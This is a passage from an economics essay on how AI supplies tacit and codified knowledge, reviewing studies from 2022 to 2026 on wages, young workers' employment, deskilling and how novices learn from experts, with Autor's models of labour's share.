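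It is also unclear how much of what the assistant passed on was tacit. The links to documents supplied codified knowledge, and the developers had trained the model to favour empathetic replies. The study did not compare the assistant with one trained on ordinary agents' chats, which would have shown how much the best agents contributed. People remained in charge of every conversation, so the study measured help for workers and did not test whether the software could have done the job alone.

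The best agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though doing so slightly lowered the quality of their work. The company kept training the assistant on these agents' chats, so their growing reliance on it risked leaving it with fewer new solutions to copy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of such a decline during the study.

### Autor's examples in late 2026

Machines can now do several of the tasks that Autor used in 2014 to illustrate the paradox. Identifying birds was the first of these they learned, as the app in Susskind's example shows.

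Driving took longer. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project that Autor described, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. Its cars no longer need a human driver ready to take over, but they still rely on detailed maps and work only within areas that the company has prepared, so Autor's comparison with a train on invisible tracks still partly applies.

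Automation of warehouse picking has been slower still. In 2014 Amazon's robots carried shelves to people, who handled the items. In May 2025 the company introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, and said it could pick and stow about three-quarters of the kinds of items in its warehouses, with people handling the rest.

Computers can now write a persuasive paragraph, which was once a good example of something they could not do. In his March lecture *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) described an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which 453 graduates did writing tasks typical of their occupations. ChatGPT cut the average time from 27 minutes to 17, and graders gave the results higher marks. A third of the people with access handed in its first answer unedited, and those who edited it scored no higher than ChatGPT's raw output. The experiment dates from 2023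 and used a much weaker model than today's. The tasks called for fairly generic writing, though, and some participants later said that ChatGPT was no use in their real jobs because it lacked information about their customers or products. Their complaint fits Piore's view that much of what workers know is specific to a particular setting.

Machines' record at developing hypotheses is more mixed, but they are now very good at working out how something unfamiliar behaves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on a test of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. It scored 99.9 per cent when it could carry its reasoning forward from one step to the next, and 62.7 per cent when it could keep only its own notes. On 96 per cent of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. Players of these games have to guess a rule, test it and revise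 it, as scientists do on a larger scale.

Models are much worse at judging which ideas deserve years of work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six language models read the research literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models took up similar problems and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know who had written what gave their lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper, which suggests that these were not mostly good ideas that researchers had missed. In the experts' ratings, the models trailed researchers most on expected success and least on presentation. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, since a published paper usually presents an idea that has already worked.

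*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured judgement more directly by asking models to choose between proposals for research on AI safety. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs on which these researchers felt strongly. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60 per cent of the pairs, where guessing would give 50. The paper estimated that an experienced researcher would agree on 77 per cent. With so few pairs, a score can easily be off by five points or more, so 60 per cent is only just distinguishable from guessing, but the gap between the model and the researchers is too large to be luck.

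This weakness may come from a lack of suitable examples. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, tested eleven leading models on research pitches in management and found that they barely beat chance. Models they trained further on journals' publication decisions did better than both the leading models and human experts. Editors can't fully explain how they make such decisions, so the trained models seem to have acquired tacit judgement, much as a machine acquired the best agents' skill in customer service. However, the models learned which work journals publish, and journals can misjudge which ideas are good. Baig and colleagues class the evaluation of research ideas as a task whose results are hard to verify. In Go or the ARC games, it is clear at once whether a machine has succeeded. With a research proposal the answer may take years,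 and until then a machine can learn only from people's opinions.

### What Autor has said since

Autor (2022), in *The labor market impacts of technological change*, still thought it useful to treat jobs as bundles of tasks, but accepted that AI had overturned the other part of his framework, the claim that computers could do only tasks with explicit rules. He wrote that "computers now know more than they can tell us," so Polanyi's paradox applied in reverse. He repeated an irony he had noted in 2014, that a model trained to recognise chairs does not show what makes something a chair.

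By then Autor found it harder to say what AI could not do than what it could. He was not convinced by the argument that machines lack the grasp of context that important decisions require, because the evidence was that people do not make such decisions reliably. He still expected people to keep an advantage in judgement, creativity and forming hypotheses, assuming that human-level general AI was decades away if it came at all. He thought that even the most advanced systems of the day could not draw general conclusions from a few observations. GPT-6 Astra's results show that AI can now do this, at least in games. It also wrote down the rules of the games as it worked them out, so some machines can now put part of what they have learned into words. However, the games have short, definite rules to find, and there may be no such rules for recognising a chair.

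In his 2026 lecture, Autor still used Polanyi's distinction to separate AI from older computing, but he spent more time on how people will acquire judgement if AI does the junior work they used to learn from. He discussed a study of four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI found a growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The opposite happened to the customer-service agents during outages. Autor stressed that the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI and that nobody knew how many growths there were to find.

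The way a machine presents its advice may affect whether people learn from it. In another experiment that Autor described, 628 people chose exercises for fictional characters with help from an AI system. When the system only listed the reasons for its recommendation, people were no better at choosing on their own afterwards than those who had received no help. They did improve when it predicted which exercise they would have picked and explained why its own choice was better. Autor pointed out that such research assumes people have something to add. He thought this was certainly not always true, and that in driving, flying and diagnosis it might be true only for a time.

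## What AI has done to the value of schooling and experience, 2022 to 2026

Economists largely agree that AI can now do work whose rules nobody has written down, but they disagree about which kind of knowledge it supplies. Some think it mainly supplies codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals. Judgement gained through practice would then become scarcer by comparison, and employers should pay more for it. Others think AI supplies the tacit skill itself, as the customer-service assistant seemed to do when it passed the best agents' habits on to novices, so experience should lose value. A law firm would pay less for a good degree and more for years of handling cases if the first view is right, but less for those years if the second is.

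Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs took the second view in a 2025 model, which Autor discussed in his March lecture. In the model, less knowledgeable workers handle common problems and pass the hard ones to experts. If AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable gain most, because they get expert help cheaply. If AI can work on its own, it competes with them, and the most knowledgeable gain by overseeing many machines. Autor called the model "formally elegant" but "profoundly reductive", and thought its relevance was unclear.

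### What employers pay for schooling and experience

Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, looked for signs of the first view in American wages. They used hourly pay from January 2018 to June 2026 in the Current Population Survey, a large government survey. They ranked occupations by an index of AI exposure that other researchers had built before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They then compared the top quarter, which includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, with the bottom quarter, which includes truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters.

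Within each group, the study estimated how much more a worker with an extra year of schooling or experience earned than others in the same occupation. It then took the change in this return after the release in exposed occupations and subtracted the change in the low-exposure group.

| One more year of | Change in its return after ChatGPT (log points) |
|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.55 |
| Experience, for someone with 3 years | +0.26 |
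| Experience, for someone with 5 years | +0.23 |
| Experience, for someone with 15 years | No significant change |
| Experience, for someone with 25 years | −0.12 |

A year of schooling added 7.5 log points to pay in exposed occupations before the release, and this return then fell by about 7 per cent. In low-exposure occupations, a year of schooling added 1.7 log points both before and after.

The main specification assumes that the change in the return varies linearly with experience, so the estimates lie on a straight line. The line falls from 0.26 log points at 3 years of experience to -0.12 at 25 years, or about 0.0173 per year, and crosses zero near 18 years. More flexible curves gave the same broad pattern but no precise crossing point, and one was still close to zero at 25 years.

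One more year of experience became less valuable for people who already had more than 18 years, but they did not necessarily lose ground to newcomers, because they also have the early years that became more valuable. Adding up the changes along the line shows that the pay gap between a newcomer and someone with 25 years' experience widened by about 2.4 log points.

The paper explains these changes by treating the codified knowledge used in a job as the sum of what the worker learned at school and what the machine supplies. Suppose a worker brings 10 units and the machine none. A year of schooling that adds one unit raises the total by 10 per cent. Once the machine also supplies 10 units, the same year raises the total from 20 to 21, or 5 per cent. The extra year of schooling makes less difference, even though the worker may well produce more than before.

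In the model, practical judgement is a separate input that complements codified knowledge. When codified knowledge becomes abundant, judgement accounts for a larger share of pay. People learn fastest at the start of a career, so the return to another year of experience rises most then. Late in a career, another year adds little new judgement, and some of the skill it adds is in methods that AI has made obsolete, so its value can fall.

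In the model, the return to schooling falls however strongly the two kinds of knowledge complement each other. The early-career rise in the return to experience requires them to be strong complements, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues assumed but did not test. Without the part about obsolete methods, the return to experience would rise at every age, so the model allows for the late-career fall but does not require it. That fall would also fit the view that AI supplies some of what veterans know, but the early rise is harder to reconcile with that view. Levy Yeyati and colleagues argued that if knowledge were a single quantity and AI only gave advice, pay should depend less on experience throughout a career.

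Years of experience are only a proxy for tacit knowledge. The survey does not record how long people have practised their work, so experience is estimated as age minus years of schooling minus six. A 40-year-old with 16 years of schooling counts as having 18 years' experience, even after ten years out of work or a recent change of profession. Some tacit knowledge also stays with the workplace, as Piore argued. Huckman and Pisano found that heart surgeons' performance was partly specific to the hospital where they operated. Years of schooling are a similarly rough measure of codified knowledge, since an engineering degree and a literature degree count the same.

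The schooling result held up in several checks. Moving the release date to January 2020 produced almost no effect, and leaving out computing and mathematical occupations only reduced the fall to 0.49 log points. But the result depends heavily on the treatment of very high earners. Until 2023 the survey recorded all weekly pay above $2,884.61 as that amount, then began substituting an average for top earners. This affects 11.5 per cent of observations in exposed occupations and 0.7 per cent in the others. The main analysis treated such pay as unknown but above a limit, and applying one limit to the whole period gave a fall of 0.53. Using the official averages as actual pay gave a fall of only 0.09, because top earners then appear to earn the same however long they studied. A 2026 working paper by Absawy, which used the same survey but handled top earners differently, found that the education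 premium had risen.

The timing is also a little odd, because the return to schooling fell by 0.91 log points in the first year after ChatGPT's release, more than the average for the whole period, although the technology took time to spread. The early-career rise was much weaker with another exposure index, which rates whether a language model could save time on a task. Some signs of the late-career fall appeared before the release, which makes the fall harder to attribute to ChatGPT.

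### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, with a main sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. The same calculation gave 15 per cent in July 2025.

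Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment grew even in the most exposed occupations. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them, and young workers already in exposed jobs became less likely to leave.

Researchers suggested that AI replaces codified knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and complements the tacit knowledge of senior staff. To examine this, they scored each occupation on both kinds of knowledge. The codified score combines required education with knowledge of subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score combines required work experience and on-the-job training with activities such as coaching people and resolving conflicts. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and older workers' employment grew faster in those with high tacit scores.

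This fits the first view, but the codified score may measure little more than education. Its link with young people's employment is no longer significant once the study controls for the proportion of graduates in each occupation. The link between tacit knowledge and the employment of experienced workers holds after that adjustment. The study also used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, and found that young people's employment fell most where users mainly handed whole tasks to the AI.

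Higher interest rates are one of several other possible reasons for the fall in hiring. Rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and Iscenko and Curto Millet proposed them as an explanation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In the August version, employment of young workers grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates reduced this gap only to 17.8 points. The measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect of rates on office work.

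Remote work may make it harder to train beginners. In data from online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work reduced the gap only to about 15 points.

Adjusting for the proportion of graduates had a larger effect, halving the gap to 9 points. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have made graduates less attractive to employers. But AI could also be replacing what graduates learned, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

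The pandemic also complicates the starting point, because part of the decline reversed a boom. Exposed occupations gained 13 points on the others up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. However, they were back near their earlier position by late 2022, and the gap kept widening for more than three years after that.

The size of the effect outside ADP's customers is uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the payroll data and 2 points in a large census survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accepted in their summary of the August revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that there are "legitimate questions" about AI's role in the decline and how far the result applies elsewhere.

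### How early experience can pay more while firms hire fewer beginners

A higher return to early experience means that people with a few years' practice earn more relative to beginners, whose own pay need not rise. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate that the pay gap between a newcomer and someone with five years' experience widened by about 1.3 log points in occupations exposed to AI. A firm that can get textbook knowledge from a machine has less reason to hire someone who offers little else, which could explain both the wider pay gap and why fewer beginners are being hired.

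But the wider gap could also come from a change in who gets hired. If firms now hire only the most promising applicants, the young people who gain experience will be unusually able, and their pay will partly reflect that. Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, which their data cannot rule out because the survey does not measure ability.

Payroll records contain little direct evidence of a change in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay changed similarly across ages and levels of exposure to AI, and that young recruits' starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure. A change of one or two log points would be easy to miss beside a 19 per cent shortfall in jobs, and base pay excludes bonuses and shares. Employers are often reluctant to cut starting salaries, so they may hire fewer people instead.

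### Sharing expertise and removing it

In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), Autor argued that AI could guide people with some relevant training through decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other highly trained professionals. His model was the nurse practitioner, a nurse with additional training who can diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs, work once done by doctors. He argued that AI could create more jobs of this kind, which would raise pay for workers without elite degrees and make services cheaper for everyone else.

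In his 2026 lecture, Autor described an experiment in which Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to solve a business problem and gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant. The more educated participants outperformed the less educated by 0.55 standard deviations without the assistant, but by only 0.14 with it. However, 70 per cent of the less educated users copied the AI's text in full, compared with 60 per cent of the more educated, so some of them may have submitted better answers without gaining any expertise themselves.

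AI can reduce the pay advantage of existing experts. In one model in Autor's lecture, AI improves the work of people in the middle of the skill range and makes them closer substitutes for those at the top. Output rises, but the best workers lose some of the extra pay they earned for being scarce. Autor made a similar point in 2014, when he argued that workers gain less if other people can easily enter their field.

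In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Neil Thompson argued that the effect of automation on wages depends on whether it removes the expert or the inexpert tasks in a job. If it removes the inexpert tasks, the remaining work demands more skill and fewer people can do it, so pay rises and employment may fall. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so pay falls and employment may rise. An index of exposure to automation cannot distinguish between these cases. In his lecture, Autor used accounting as an example of losing inexpert tasks, because software does the routine calculations and leaves the professional judgement to the accountant. His example of losing expert tasks was ride-hailing, where satellite navigation supplies the knowledge of the streets that taxi drivers once had to learn, so many more people can do the work.

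When AI supplies codified or tacit knowledge, the effect on a worker's wages therefore depends mainly on which of the two makes that worker hard to replace. A lawyer valued for judging how a client or a court will react may gain from AI that supplies knowledge of the statutes. If the AI also learns to make those judgements, the lawyer becomes easier to replace, as the taxi driver did.

### How novices become experts

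If tacit skill is becoming more valuable, employers will need a way to keep producing it. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, modelled an informal bargain in which novices do routine work for experts at low pay and pick up skills that the experts cannot write down. Novices cannot easily borrow to pay for this training, because a lender can neither check what they have learned nor repossess it, so they exchange their labour for it. When a machine can do the routine work, experts have less reason to take novices on.

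The July 2025 version of the paper put a rough figure on the cost. The fall in annual growth, in percentage points, is

100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is the growth rate before automation, a is the share of entry-level tasks automated, and x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge. θ measures how widely experts differ in skill, and T is the number of years people spend in each stage, first as novices and then as experts. Ide set g at 2 per cent, x at 65 per cent, θ at 0.5 and T at 20. Automating 5 per cent of entry-level tasks then lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 per cent lowers it by about 0.35 points. With 30 per cent automated, output is 7 to 12 per cent higher after ten years than it would have been without automation, but 16 to 20 per cent lower after a century.

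Ide called these back-of-the-envelope calculations. They leave out any new junior roles or innovation that AI might bring, and they depend on an uncertain estimate of how much growth comes from tacit knowledge. The June 2026 version no longer includes them in its main results.

In that version, growth could slow even if every novice still found a job. When the best experts automate routine work, they need fewer novices, and the rest go to work for weaker experts and learn less. In Ide's illustration, each expert needs 1.7 novices before automation and 1.2 afterwards. Output jumps by 68 per cent at once, because the machines are more productive than novices and more experts can now find the staff they need. But growth drops from about 30 per cent a generation to about 10 per cent, and after three generations output is slightly lower than it would have been without automation. The best experts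 have little reason to prevent this, since novices cannot pay them the full value of the training.

The result can reverse if automation saves experts so much time that they take on more projects and hire more novices overall. Ide thought the early evidence was against this, citing Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 per cent relative to other firms. Nobody has yet tracked whether the young people these firms did not hire ended up with weaker mentors.

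There is better evidence that working beside experienced people matters. Emanuel and colleagues found that younger software engineers at a large company received more feedback when they sat near senior colleagues, and later wrote better code. An AI adviser might replace some of this teaching, but Ide points out in the 2025 version of his paper that easy access to expert advice also gives novices less reason to learn the skill themselves.

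### If no task needs people

In all these accounts, some work still needs people, which protects wages but also limits how much AI can add to output. Autor illustrated the limit with a calculation by Jones and Tonetti. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. If AI made software production infinitely productive, total output would rise by only about 2 per cent, because the rest of the economy would still limit it.

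Autor also showed what happens without such bottlenecks. While some tasks still need people, a simple version of the economy is

Y = Q^(1−α) × L^α

where Y is output, Q is computing, L is labour and α is the share of tasks that only people can do. An extra hour of work adds αY/L to output, so if computing grows and output doubles, the value of the hour doubles too. Once computers can do every task, the equation becomes

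Y = A × (Q + κL)

where A is the output from one unit of computing and κ is the amount of computing needed to replace an hour of human work. The hour now adds Aκ, which is the output from the computing it saves. If replacing the hour takes two units of computing and each unit produces $3 of output, the hour is worth $6, and it is still worth $6 after computing power has grown a thousandfold. Labour's share of the economy shrinks towards zero as computing grows. People would still have plenty of work to do, but it would make almost no difference to the economy whether they did it.
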